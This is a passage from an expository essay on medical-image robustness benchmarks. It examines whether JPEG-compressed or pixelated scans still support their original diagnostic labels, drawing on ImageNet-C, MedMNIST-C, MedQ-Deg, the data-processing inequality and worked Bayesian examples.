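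The assumption that a corrupted image keeps its label is mostly reasonable for photographs of everyday objects, since a frog saved as a low-quality JPEG is still recognisably a frog. Medical researchers then adopted tests based on this assumption for images in which the finding may be a few pixels wide.

### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the pattern for most later tests of this kind. They took the validation photographs of ImageNet, which covers 1,000 categories of object, and applied 15 types of corruption, including JPEG compression and pixelation, at five severity levels each. The result, ImageNet-C, contains 75 corrupted versions of each photograph.

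They argue for keeping the labels because snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people, and a classifier intended for safety-critical use should be as robust to them as people are. They cite experiments by others that compared people with neural networks on noisy, blurred or distorted images, but report no test of people on ImageNet-C itself.

The premise is also part of their definition. For an image x with label y, a classifier f and a corruption c, corruption robustness is the average, over all the corruptions, of

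P( f(c(x)) = y )

The classifier receives the corrupted image c(x), while y remains the label of the clean one. The definition does not account for images whose correct label can no longer be determined. Probabilistic robustness, the chance that a prediction stays the same after a random change to the image, has the same problem. A second benchmark in the paper, ImageNet-P, compares a model's predictions on slightly altered versions of a photograph with each other instead of with the label, but its ten main alterations do not include JPEG compression or pixelation.

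Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severity levels as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing". The settings for each level are in their published code, and YAMLE, a machine-learning toolkit, includes an adapted version of that code. The table shows the settings for images larger than 64 pixels on a side, with the coarseness of JPEG rounding calculated from Q.

| Severity level | JPEG quality | Rounding steps, relative to Q 50 | Pixelation: image shrinks to | A 224-pixel side becomes |
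|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 2 times | 60% | 134 pixels |
| 2 | 18 | 2.8 times | 50% | 112 pixels |
| 3 | 15 | 3.3 times | 40% | 89 pixels |
| 4 | 10 | 5 times | 30% | 67 pixels |
| 5 | 7 | 7.1 times | 25% | 56 pixels |

These settings are harsh by medical standards, since four of the five levels are below Q 23.1, the average point at which Flint's eight physicians judged JPEG distortion to become clinically meaningful. The harm may be greater than this comparison suggests, because classifiers usually receive shrunken images, in which each 8×8 block covers more anatomy.

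The single bright pixel from the earlier worked example still leaves a trace at JPEG level 1 if it lies in certain parts of its block, but at level 2 it disappears wherever it lies. Pixelation level 5 averages over 4×4 squares, as in that example.

The severity of each level also depends on image size. For images of 32 pixels or less, the same code lowers Q from 80 at level 1 to 40 at level 5, so even level 5 compresses these images less harshly than level 1 compresses larger ones.

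### Corruption error, with numbers

Some corruptions are harder than others for every model. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. If E(s) is the model's error rate at severity s and A(s) is AlexNet's, the corruption error (CE) for one type of corruption is

CE = Σₛ E(s) / Σₛ A(s)

where s runs from 1 to 5. The relative corruption error first subtracts the errors that each model already makes on clean images:

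Relative CE = Σₛ (E(s) − E(clean)) / Σₛ (A(s) − A(clean))

Both are usually multiplied by 100, so AlexNet always scores 100. Lower scores are better. The mean corruption error, the main figure reported, is the average CE over the 15 corruptions.

AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean photographs and, averaged over the five levels of JPEG compression, 60.7% of compressed ones. ResNet-50, a later and deeper network, misclassifies 23.9% and about 46.7%. Its CE for JPEG compression is 46.7/60.7, or 77%, and its relative CE is (46.7 − 23.9)/(60.7 − 43.5) = 22.8/17.2, or about 132%. Under pixelation, AlexNet's average error is 71.8% and ResNet-50's is about 55.3%, which gives a CE of 77% and a relative CE of 111%.

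ResNet-50 therefore makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted photographs but loses more of the accuracy it started with. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness itself barely changed between the two networks, and that most of the apparent progress came from better accuracy on clean images.

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" notes that fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, which is one reason it divides a model's errors by AlexNet's. The division corrects for difficulty, but it can't separate a difficult image from an impossible one, because both appear only as errors by the model and by AlexNet.

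### How the premise entered medicine

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* brought the method to pathology in 2022, applying nine corruptions to patches from two sets of tissue images. Unusually, the researchers also had experts view 135 corrupted patches from each set. The experts judged 127 patches from one set and 130 from the other realistic, and correctly recognised 118 and 127 respectively.

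So the experts failed on 17 patches from one set (13%) and 8 from the other (6%), but a model that misses the original label on one of these patches is still marked wrong. Some of the failures may be ordinary mistakes, since pathologists also misread clean patches, but they do suggest that keeping the original label is only approximately right. If the 135 patches were spread evenly over nine corruptions and five levels, the experts saw three at each level of each corruption, which is too few to tell whether strong JPEG compression or pixelation was to blame.

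The study reports an AlexNet error of 20.99% under JPEG compression and puts most of the breakdown by corruption in an appendix. It defines corruption error and relative corruption error differently from ImageNet-C, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

*Assessing and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models with Corruption Emulation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later extended the list for pathology to 21 corruptions at five severities, derived from physical causes between tissue preparation and scanning. This should make the corruptions more realistic, but the corrupted images may still be unreadable, since a laboratory can easily produce a real slide that nobody can read.

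In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) applied the method to 12 datasets from nine kinds of imaging, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of skin lesions, all at 224×224 pixels. They used JPEG compression and pixelation on every dataset and chose the other corruptions to suit each one. They set the severities themselves after reviewing the literature and do not report having clinicians check them. The values are in the accompanying code, which the University of Bamberg's *MedMNIST-C* page describes as a registry of predefined intensities.

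Di Salvo and colleagues report JPEG and pixelation only as part of a combined "digital" category. They use balanced error, which gives every class equal weight so that a common diagnosis can't dominate the score. With AlexNet's error set to 100, ResNet-50 scored 177 on digital corruptions, its worst category, while ViT-B, a newer transformer network, scored 74. On the photographs in ImageNet-C, by contrast, ResNet-50 comfortably beat AlexNet on both JPEG and pixelation. Di Salvo and colleagues suspect that the size of the training sets plays a part. A network's robustness on photographs seems to predict its robustness on medical images poorly.

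Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, built another benchmark, MediMeta-C, partly because they considered MedMNIST-C's images too low in resolution. MediMeta-C applies seven corruptions, each at five severities, to five datasets. They list no severity values and report no check by clinicians. They name JPEG artefacts as an example of compression error, but their results cover pixelation and not JPEG compression.

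They tested vision-language models, which link images with text, including their own RobustMedCLIP. They adapted it from a medical model, BioMedCLIP, using 10% of the clean training images from each dataset. The table gives RobustMedCLIP's accuracy on both benchmarks in per cent, with the figures for pixelated images averaged over the five severities. OCT, or optical coherence tomography, produces cross-sectional images of the retina.

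| Type of image | MediMeta-C, clean | MediMeta-C, pixelated | MedMNIST-C, clean | MedMNIST-C, pixelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 80.1 | 24.1 | 70.1 | 56.8 |
| Breast (mammograms; ultrasound) | 60.7 | 61.5 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 60.9 | 46.5 | 87.0 | 70.0 |
| Photographs of the retina | 79.4 | 74.4 | 12.8 | 11.7 |
| Retinal OCT | 67.7 | 28.3 | 46.5 | 30.5 |

Pixelation severely reduced the model's performance on blood cells and OCT in MediMeta-C. Its 28.3% accuracy on OCT is little better than guessing among four classes. The same model lost only 13 points on blood cells in MedMNIST-C, where the task is also to sort cells into eight types. The two benchmarks use different images, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that pixelation at levels 1 to 5 is much stronger in MediMeta-C than in MedMNIST-C.

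Pixelation did not reduce RobustMedCLIP's accuracy on the mammograms at all, and the likely reason is that the model had not learned to read them. The mammograms come from a dataset of calcifications labelled benign or malignant, which is close to the central hard case for this subject. A model that doesn't use the calcifications to classify an image loses no accuracy when pixelation removes them. RobustMedCLIP scored 60.7% on clean images, barely above the 60.43% it would get by giving every mammogram the same answer. Another model in the comparison, UniMedCLIP, scored exactly 39.57% under every condition, as it would if it always gave the opposite answer.

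Retinal photographs have the same problem. Imam and colleagues suggest that anatomical context protects models on these images, but a model that always gave the same answer would score about 79% on the retinal dataset, almost exactly what RobustMedCLIP scored on clean images.

Imam and colleagues tell users to train models only on clean images, and argue that this guarantees that any loss of accuracy comes from distribution shift instead of overfitting to particular corruptions. The rule helps to exclude overfitting, but a model may also fail because the corrupted image has lost information, which the rule does not exclude.

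### Severities matched by SSIM

When researchers set severities by hand, level 3 blur may be far worse than level 3 JPEG. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, tried to put different corruptions on one scale using SSIM, the similarity score described earlier. Level 1 covers scores from 0.90 to 0.98, level 2 from 0.80 to 0.89, and so on down to level 5, from 0.50 to 0.59. For each corruption, software repeatedly halves the range of possible settings until it finds one that brings the image into the required band. Some corruptions never reach the lowest-scoring band.

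The benchmark has 40 corruptions, 12 general and 28 specific to one kind of imaging. Cui and colleagues used it to test two models for segmentation, which means outlining a structure such as a polyp or a brain tumour. They measured each outline's overlap with the correct one as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. Pixelation did the most damage of any general corruption, though some specific ones, such as reflections of light, were also highly damaging. Most losses were modest, and the average fall in overlap across all corruptions was 0.025 for models with every parameter retrained and 0.048 for models adapted with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

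The vision-language models' results varied far more by task. In visual grounding, the model must draw a box around whatever a text describes, and the box counts as correct if its overlap with the true one is at least 0.5. Compression artefacts lowered the grounding accuracy of medical models adapted with LoRA by 32.9 points, and Gaussian noise lowered it by 32.6. When unadapted models answered questions about images, blur was the worst corruption and lowered scores by only about 8 points. Captioning scores hardly changed. BLEU, which measures a caption's overlap in wording with a reference caption on a scale from 0 to 1, never fell by as much as 0.025.

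The stable captions are weak evidence that the models still interpret the images correctly. Replacing "benign" with "malignant" may reverse the patient's treatment but changes BLEU only slightly, because only one word differs. A model can also write a plausible caption from the type of scan and the part of the body, which remain recognizable under heavy compression. Grounding is a stricter test because the model has to locate a specific structure. But a large drop in grounding performance doesn't show whether the structure had become invisible or the adapted model was merely fragile, and Cui and colleagues report no clinician readings that could distinguish between these explanations.

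The newest models in these medical benchmarks are MedGemma-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-flash, both in MedFM-Robust. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the size of the drops may be out of date. But a stronger model can't recover a finding that the corruption has removed.

### Keeping the label only for mild damage

In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) applied this view only to mild damage. They took 200 images each from brain MRI, retinal OCT and chest X-ray, half of them normal, and added noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation at two strengths. They didn't test JPEG compression or pixelation. They held that an image with a weak artefact was still interpretable and kept its label. They classed images with strong artefacts as ungradable, and the correct response to those was to flag poor quality.

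The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and MedGemma, did poorly on both parts. Their average accuracy on clean images was 0.645 for MRI, 0.602 for OCT and 0.604 for X-ray. Guessing would score 0.5, so they had little accuracy to lose. Weak artefacts caused relative drops of 3.34%, 9.06% and 10.46%. The models flagged only 19.4%, 12.8% and 11.5% of the images with strong artefacts.

On one set of badly degraded brain scans, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged poor quality in 62.9% of cases when it could answer freely, but in 5.1% when the prompt asked only for a category. Benchmarks in the style of ImageNet-C always ask for a category, so a model that would have recognised an unreadable image cannot report it. Its forced guess is then scored as an error or, by chance, as a success.

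Cheng and colleagues fixed the strength of the artefacts in advance and acknowledge that future work needs a measured threshold between weak and strong. Their handling of rotation shows why one is needed. They count strongly rotated scans as ungradable and expect the model to flag them, but they also remark that rotation only changes an image's orientation. A radiologist would turn the scan upright and read it. In a separate test, they used retinal photographs that ophthalmologists had already graded as unreadable, which is a sounder basis for expecting the model to flag an image. MedGemma flagged 78% of them.

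### The case for holding the model responsible

A strong argument for fixed labels is that they take less work than reader studies. PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* applies any of the ImageNet-C corruptions to a 224-pixel image with a single line of code. The pan-Canadian study of compression needed more than 100 radiologists. Developers who want to compare dozens of versions of a classifier can't organise a reader study for each.

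The tests are also repeatable. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, everyone should preferably use the same stored ImageNet-C image files so that a model always gets the same score, and the project's leaderboard ranks models by mean corruption error.

A ranking of models can stay correct even when a fair number of labels are wrong. Suppose model A misclassifies 20% of legible images and model B misclassifies 40%. If corruption makes 30% of the images illegible and both models get all of those wrong, their error rates rise to 44% and 58%. A still ranks first, but its error rate is now 76% of B's instead of half, which understates its lead.

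The models' ranking can change if they handle illegible images differently. Suppose that 90% of the illegible images are benign, and that B labels all of them benign while A labels all of them malignant. B's overall error is then 31% and A's is 41%, so B ranks higher even though it is worse at reading legible images. This could realistically happen, because medical datasets often have one class much larger than the others, as the retinal photographs in MediMeta-C do.

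Defenders' more fundamental argument is that a patient's disease does not depend on the file format. If a biopsy found cancer, "no cancer" is wrong at Q 7 just as it is at Q 100, and a patient who goes home untreated suffers the same harm. A hospital that knows its images arrive heavily compressed has good reason to ask how often a classifier will be wrong about its patients, whatever the cause.

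Retraining provides direct evidence that the model is at fault for some of the failures. Di Salvo and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on images with the same kinds of corruption as the test images. Its average AUROC on the corrupted test sets rose from 0.841 to 0.933. When they left the tested category of corruption out of training, the gain was still 0.040. Since training can't add detail to a test image, the original network must have failed to use information that was still there. These figures are averages over all corruptions, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain applied to JPEG or pixelation.

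### Whether the corrupted image still shows the disease

A biopsy can confirm that the patient has cancer, but blaming the model also assumes that the compressed mammogram still shows it. That is very likely true for a large mass at Q 25, but it may well be false for a faint cluster of specks at Q 10, in which case no reader could support the label from the image.

Training on corrupted images with their original labels helps only if the images still show the detail needed for the diagnosis. Otherwise, it rewards the model for guessing or for relying on some other feature that happens to accompany the disease. In that case, the useful remedy is to reject the file and ask for a better one.

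Matching severities by SSIM and keeping the label only for the mild levels is not a reliable safeguard. The mammogram that lost all five of its specks in the earlier example still had a mean SSIM of 0.9998, which is too close to the original to qualify even for level 1 in MedFM-Robust, which starts at 0.98.

Equal scores can also conceal very different kinds of damage. Where a corruption leaves the average brightness of a small window unchanged, and the two small constants are negligible, SSIM reduces to

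SSIM ≈ 2σₓᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²)

Suppose software lowers an image's contrast by shrinking every pixel's difference from the average to a fraction a of its original size. The formula becomes 2a/(1 + a²), which is 0.55 when a is 0.3, putting the image in level 5, the most severe. Yet a radiologist could recover most of the original image by narrowing the display window, since the pattern is intact apart from some rounding.

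Now suppose pixelation produces the same score. If the window contains whole squares, the formula becomes 2r/(1 + r), where r is the share of the original variance that remains after averaging. For a score of 0.55, r is 0.38. The other 62%, which includes all variation finer than a square, is permanently lost. The pixelated image may therefore have lost the finding, even though it is at the same level 5 as an image that has kept nearly all its diagnostic detail.

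Empty background makes the scale even less reliable. JPEG leaves a uniformly black area almost unchanged, so SSIM there is close to 1. If 60% of a mammogram is black background and the mean SSIM is 0.90, the mean over the breast is only 0.75. The image is then graded level 1 even though the damage to the tissue is level 3. A larger breast with the same overall score would be less degraded, because background would make up less of the image.

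SSIM-matched levels are still better than arbitrary ones for comparing how models respond to equal changes in the pixels. But they can't establish that two images are equally readable, or that either is readable at all. People who know how to read the images have to judge that, as in MedQ-Deg, a medical benchmark for which radiologists set the severity levels.

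## The view that corruption can remove the evidence for the diagnosis

People who hold this third view argue that compression and pixelation can change what anyone can conclude from an image. They accept that a biopsy result stays true and that many compressed images remain good enough for diagnosis. Their argument is that a radiologist tells disease from health by details that look different in the two, and corruption can make those details look the same. If a malignant and a benign lesion end up as identical pixels, every reader and every model must give both the same answer and will be wrong about one of them.

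### Meaning kept, lost or reversed

A corrupted image keeps its clinical meaning if competent readers reach the same diagnosis or decision as they would from the original, even if the image looks worse. It loses its meaning if they become unsure or disagree with each other. Its meaning is reversed if they agree on a different reading.

The same mammogram can end up in any of these states. Under mild JPEG compression, the specks of calcium blur but still form a countable cluster. Under pixelation, they may merge into a pale patch that one radiologist calls calcium and another calls noise. At Q 10, the specks may disappear, and every radiologist may report a normal breast. This kind of reversal is the most dangerous outcome because radiologists have no reason to ask for a better copy of an image that looks normal.

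Corruption could also make a healthy image look suspicious. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) examined how vision-language models score the quality of corrupted images and found some unexpected scores. It suggests that models may mistake noise for clinical features, particularly in mammograms, where some corruption looks a little like calcifications or masses. This is a plausible guess about the cause.

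Whether an image keeps its clinical meaning depends on the clinical question and on the reader. A mammogram that has lost its specks may still be good enough to rule out a large mass. *Lossy Image Compression in a Preclinical Multimodal Imaging Study* cites an experiment in which three radiologists assessed compressed brain MRI. No radiologist's assessments showed a statistically significant difference at a compression ratio of 20:1, but one radiologist's did at 40:1.

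### Why processing cannot add evidence

Information theory has a general result, the data-processing inequality, that supports this view. Let Y be the patient's condition, X the original image and M the corrupted one. The mutual information between Y and X is

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the patient before anyone sees the image, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits. As Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, explain, any processed version of the image satisfies

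I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

In words, processing an image can't increase what it reveals about the patient. *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) gives a short proof, which splits the information in both images together in two ways:

I(Y; X, M) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; M | X) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; X | M)

The term I(Y; M | X) is what the corrupted image adds for someone who already has the original. It is zero because the software made M from X alone, using no other information about the patient. The term I(Y; X | M) is what the original adds for someone who has only the corrupted image, and it can't be negative. The inequality follows, and I(Y; X | M) equals the information lost.

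The proof also applies to software that sharpens or enlarges a damaged image. A program trained on thousands of other mammograms can draw plausible specks in a grey square, but its output adds no evidence about whether this patient had any. An earlier scan or the patient's family history would be new evidence, because neither comes from the damaged file.

The inequality doesn't show that compression is harmful, because its two sides are equal when the discarded detail has no bearing on the diagnosis. Radiologists who defend compression say this is the case within their limits. The inequality also holds only on average, so corruption can by luck push a reader towards the right answer in a single case.

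Nor does the inequality apply directly to what a human reader gets out of an image. If software shuffles the pixels in a known order, the mutual information stays the same because the shuffle is reversible, yet no radiologist could read the result. Lu and colleagues therefore use a second quantity, V-information, which counts only what a limited observer can use:

I_V(X → Y) = H(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average uncertainty that any predictor in a chosen family V can achieve. The family might be all the classifiers that one network design can produce. Unlike mutual information, V-information can rise when an image is processed. For example, removing noise adds no evidence to an image, but it may help a radiologist who could not see past the noise.

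In *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found that, in the cases they studied, denoising could also remove information needed to detect a faint signal. They had trained networks to bring noisy simulated scans closer to their noise-free versions. They warn that important details can become harder to see while SSIM improves.

In these terms, information loss is a fall in mutual information. If corruption lowers only V-information, the evidence is still in the image, and another reader or model may be able to use it.

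### How a 69% chance of cancer becomes 18%

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 patients have mammograms and 100 of them have cancer, so the chance of cancer before anyone looks at the images is 10%. In the original images, some patients have a fine line of calcium, some have a round clump and the rest have neither. Pixelation turns both the line and the clump into the same pale square.

| What the image shows | With cancer | Without cancer | Chance of cancer |
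|---|---|---|---|
| Original: fine line | 60 | 27 | 69% |
| Original: clump | 20 | 333 | 6% |
| Original: neither | 20 | 540 | 4% |
| Pixelated: pale square | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| Pixelated: no square | 20 | 540 | 4% |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which *Diagnostic tests performance indices* gives in terms of odds:

odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a finding is among patients with the disease than among those without it. The fine line appears in 60% of patients with cancer and 3% of those without, a ratio of 20. The odds of cancer before the finding are 1 to 9, so the odds after it are 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. The pale square appears in 80% of patients with cancer and 40% of those without, a ratio of 2, so the odds after it are 2 to 9, a probability of 18%.

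No reader can do better than this with the pixelated image. Li and colleagues define the ideal observer, which sets the upper limit on performance, as one that decides by the likelihood ratio of the whole image. Here that ratio is only 2. Pixelation reduces the mutual information from 0.156 bits to 0.044, a loss of almost three-quarters.

Whether the patient's treatment changes depends on how certain a doctor wants to be before acting. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* describes a framework by Pauker and Kassirer in which the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. If acting brings a benefit B to a patient with the disease and a harm C to one without it, acting is worthwhile when the chance of disease exceeds C / (B + C). Suppose the threshold is 30%, which means the harm is three-sevenths of the benefit. For the same patient, a doctor who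 sees the fine line and puts the chance of disease at 69% acts, while one who sees only the pale square and puts it at 18% does not.

The decision reverses at any threshold between 18% and 69%, but not outside that range. Thresholds vary, so the same loss of detail can change one decision but not another. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lesion in the lung. For breast biopsy, the usual threshold is about 2%, so the patient in the example would have a biopsy with either image.

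The 18% also assumes that the reader knows the image is pixelated and allows for it. Suppose instead that heavy JPEG compression erases all the calcium from every mammogram. The images then provide no evidence about cancer, so the correct estimate for each patient is still 10%. A reader who thinks the calcium was never there will estimate 4%, as for an original image with neither a line nor a clump. For that reader the meaning has reversed, whereas a reader who knew about the compression would recognise that the meaning was lost.

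### MedQ-Deg and its screened images

Testing a model fairly requires images that are damaged but still readable. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt so far to select such images with the help of experts. It takes multiple-choice questions about medical images from three existing benchmarks and damages the images in 18 ways, which gives 24,894 question–answer pairs covering seven kinds of image, including CT, MRI and tissue slides.

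Three board-certified radiologists set the severity levels. For each type of damage, they viewed a continuous range of strengths and marked L1 where diagnostic features were still intact and L2 where diagnosis was difficult but still feasible. L0 is the undamaged original.

The radiologists then reviewed every damaged image with its question. They rejected a pair if the damage had completely destroyed the features needed for the answer, or if the question was easy to answer from its text alone. This review removed about 8.3% of the pairs. That figure also includes pairs rejected for poor originals, unsuitable kinds of image and damage too slight to notice, so it can't be used to estimate how often corruption destroys a diagnosis. But at least some of the criteria are based on the main point of the third view, that a corrupted image can stop supporting its label.

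The review has some weaknesses. Radiologists judged the images, but dermatologists, pathologists and endoscopists normally interpret three of the seven kinds. Liu and colleagues also don't report how well the radiologists could answer the questions from the damaged images. Finally, the rule excludes only complete destruction, so the pale square in the example above would probably pass because something is still visible, even though most of the evidence has gone.

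Questions answerable from text alone are also hard to spot by eye. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of shortcuts in medical image questions, experts checked whether the wording of the options made the right answer stand out, and whether the question contained unnecessary cues or the image unnecessary hints. A model that uses such shortcuts keeps its accuracy when the image becomes useless, so the damage looks milder than it is. Running the models without images would measure this effect, but Liu and colleagues report no such test.

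They tested 40 models that accept both images and text. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, calculated from their results for each model.

| Models | L0, clean | L1, mild | L2, strong | Fall from L0 to L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 commercial | 65.9 | 65.0 | 60.2 | 5.7 points |
| 21 open, general-purpose | 58.6 | 57.3 | 52.8 | 5.8 points |
| 10 medical | 63.7 | 62.5 | 57.9 | 5.8 points |
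| All 40 | 61.5 | 60.4 | 55.7 | 5.8 points |

Medical training evidently gave no special protection. The fall at L2 ranged from 3.1 points for Janus-Pro to 8.6 for the larger Gemma-3, and three models did slightly better at L1 than on clean images. Liu and colleagues describe a "cliff effect", in which accuracy holds up under mild damage and then collapses, but an average fall of 5.8 points is too small to call a collapse. Two levels of damage are also too few to reveal a cliff, because the increase in damage from L0 to L1 need not equal the increase from L1 to L2. The absolute scores are out of date, because the commercial models included GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are all now well behind the best available.

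None of the 18 types of damage is JPEG compression. The closest to pixelation is "low resolution" (3,046 of the 20,588 damaged items), which shrinks an image and enlarges it again. This produces the hard-edged squares of true pixelation only if the software enlarges the image by repeating pixels, which Liu and colleagues don't specify. Gaussian blur (470 items) removes fine detail in a similar way. Both belong to the "resolution and blur" category, in which accuracy fell by 3.0 points on average across L1 and L2. That category also includes motion blur and air bubbles on tissue slides, so the 3.0 points don't measure the effect of pixelation alone.

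Accuracy fell most for imaging artefacts (5.4 points), such as streaks in CT scans made from too few X-ray views, and for motion (4.6 points). About 91% of the motion items are just rotated images. Rotation removes hardly any diagnostic detail, yet the motion category lowered the models' accuracy more than the resolution and blur category did. The size of a model's drop in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence the image has lost.

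Liu and colleagues also compared the models on 2,000 clinical images with real damage and found nearly the same ranking as with simulated damage. This supports using the benchmark to choose between models, but it doesn't establish whether the real images had kept their clinical meaning.

### Calibration shift

A model that receives an unreadable image should become less sure of its answer. Liu and colleagues measured confidence by asking each model the same question ten times and checking how consistently it answered. If pᵢ is the share of runs that chose option i, and K is the number of options, the confidence for a question x is

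C(x) = 1 − H(x) / log K, where H(x) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Ten identical answers give a confidence of 1, and answers spread evenly over all the options give 0. With four options, nine votes for one and a single vote for another give 0.77. The calibration shift is average confidence minus accuracy:

Δ = (1/n) Σₓ C(x) − accuracy

where n is the number of questions. A model that always repeats its answer and is right 60% of the time has a shift of 0.40. Liu and colleagues found a positive shift for every model at every level of damage, and it grew from L0 to L2. They call this the AI Dunning-Kruger effect, after the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. In one of their examples, a model correctly found a liver lesion on a clean CT scan. After they added streaks to the scan, the lesion was still visible, but the model missed it with similar confidence.

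The measure is flawed because consistency is not a probability of being right. If a model votes nine to one on every question and is right 90% of the time, its votes match its accuracy exactly. But its consistency score is 0.77, so its shift is 0.77 − 0.90 = −0.13, which counts as underconfidence. Part of the trend also comes from how the shift is calculated. If accuracy falls by 5.8 points and the votes stay equally consistent, the shift rises by 0.058 even if the model is no more confident. For the same reason, weaker models will tend to have larger shifts.

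Even so, the result matters for safety because the models' answers stayed largely consistent when accuracy fell, so a hospital could not rely on repeated runs to catch damaged images. The models might have been able to report a bad image if the prompt had not told them to output a single letter and nothing else. Some models have detected damage when researchers asked about image quality directly. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, one model's quality score for pixelated retinal photographs fell by 67.7%.

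### How ImageNet-C's settings compare with physicians' limits

MedQ-Deg contains no JPEG images, so the best available check on JPEG benchmarks is a comparison with Flint's physicians, who on average judged images clinically compromised at Q 23.1. *Determining optimal medical image compression* reports that their answers were roughly bell-shaped. On a normal curve with the same mean and spread, about 40% of answers would put the limit above Q 25, ImageNet-C's mildest setting, about 75% above Q 18, the second level, and about 95% above Q 10, the fourth. If those judgements carried over, physicians would consider most of the benchmark's JPEG images unfit for clinical use.

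The physicians' results can't be compared directly with ImageNet-C, mainly because the images differ in size. The physicians' images measured from 512×512 to 2,328×2,320 pixels, while the ImageNet-C functions on PyPI take 224×224 images. An 8×8-pixel block therefore spans up to about ten times as much of the image's width in the benchmark, which suggests that the benchmark's settings are even harsher than the comparison implies.

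The screen may have biased the result in the same direction. The physicians set their limits on a 1,280×800-pixel screen, which is too small to show the largest images whole at full resolution. If the software shrank those images to fit, it would have hidden some of the compression damage, and the physicians may have accepted a lower Q than they would have on a radiology monitor.

The same Q may not produce the same rounding, because the encoders also differ. Flint used ImageJ, a program for analysing scientific images, whereas YAMLE's code saves files with a Python imaging library.

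The comparison is enough to show that benchmark designers shouldn't assume labels remain valid at these settings. It can't establish the level at which an image loses the evidence for a particular diagnosis, because Flint did not test diagnosis.

### Experts disagree about clean images too

Critics of the third view can point out that experts also disagree about undamaged images, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that corruption removed the evidence. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked the labels of chest X-rays from two widely used public collections. They disagreed about whether to accept the label in 24 of 120 cases from one collection and 23 of 120 from the other. Both accepted fewer than half of the labels for pneumonia, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and lung cancer.

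The paper attributes the disagreements to poor image quality, but its figures don't establish that. Pneumonia can look like other conditions even on a good X-ray, and the radiologists often changed the label from pneumonia to fluid around the lung or partial lung collapse.

The critics are right that disagreement between radiologists over a compressed image does not by itself show that compression removed diagnostic evidence, since they might also have disagreed over the original. The two disagreement rates have to be compared. If the same two radiologists disagreed on 20% of the originals and 35% of the compressed versions, compression could account for at most the extra 15 percentage points, and some of that increase might be chance.

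Disagreement between experts is also an unreliable test because it can fall when an image becomes misleading. If a lesion vanishes, experts who disagreed about it in the original may all report a normal image. A test for lost meaning therefore has to compare readers' conclusions from the corrupted image with their conclusions from the original, and with the biopsy result where there is one.

### A model may be right where readers cannot be

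Another objection is that a model may be right to report cancer from a badly compressed mammogram that every radiologist would call normal. The outcome label still holds, and perhaps the model can use faint patterns that people can't see.

A corrupted image could in principle still contain evidence that radiologists can't see, so their failure to find something doesn't prove that the mutual information between the image and the diagnosis is zero. A faint trace of a speck, a few grey levels above its surroundings, may be invisible on a screen but easy for software to measure. Such an image has lost its clinical meaning, which depends on what a competent reader can support, but still contains some evidence. MedQ-Deg can't show how often this happens, because the radiologists removed the images in which they judged the needed features destroyed.

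The data-processing inequality still limits what any model can achieve. In the example of 1,000 patients, the best possible model for the original images reports cancer whenever it finds a fine line. It raises 27 false alarms and misses 40 cancers, a total of 67 errors. With the pixelated images, cancer is never the more likely answer, so the model that makes the fewest errors calls every patient healthy and misses all 100 cancers. The best possible accuracy therefore drops from 93.3% to 90%. A benchmark that keeps the original labels would count the 33 extra errors against the model, although no model could do better with the pixelated images.

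Retraining the model on pixelated mammograms would not recover a single one of the missed cancers without adding at least as many false alarms.

A correct answer on an unreadable image may also be a guess, or come from something that is only correlated with cancer in the training data, such as the scanner a specialist clinic uses. One partial check is to cover the place where the specks were and run the model again. If it still predicts cancer, it was not relying on the specks.

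## How much compression or pixelation changes a classifier's decision

On all three views, a classifier's answers will change once an image is damaged badly enough. The views differ on how much damage that takes and why. If compression within the published limits is harmless, a classifier should give nearly the same answers at 20:1 as on the original. If the model is usually at fault, its answers may change at mild compression, but training on compressed images should correct them. If compression removes the evidence, some answers will stay wrong no matter how the model is trained, and errors should appear on small findings before large ones.

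Experiments on classifiers can test these predictions only if the detail that compression removes would otherwise have reached the network. In the best-known study of mammograms, most of that detail probably would not have reached the network even without compression.

### Mammograms at up to 11,000:1

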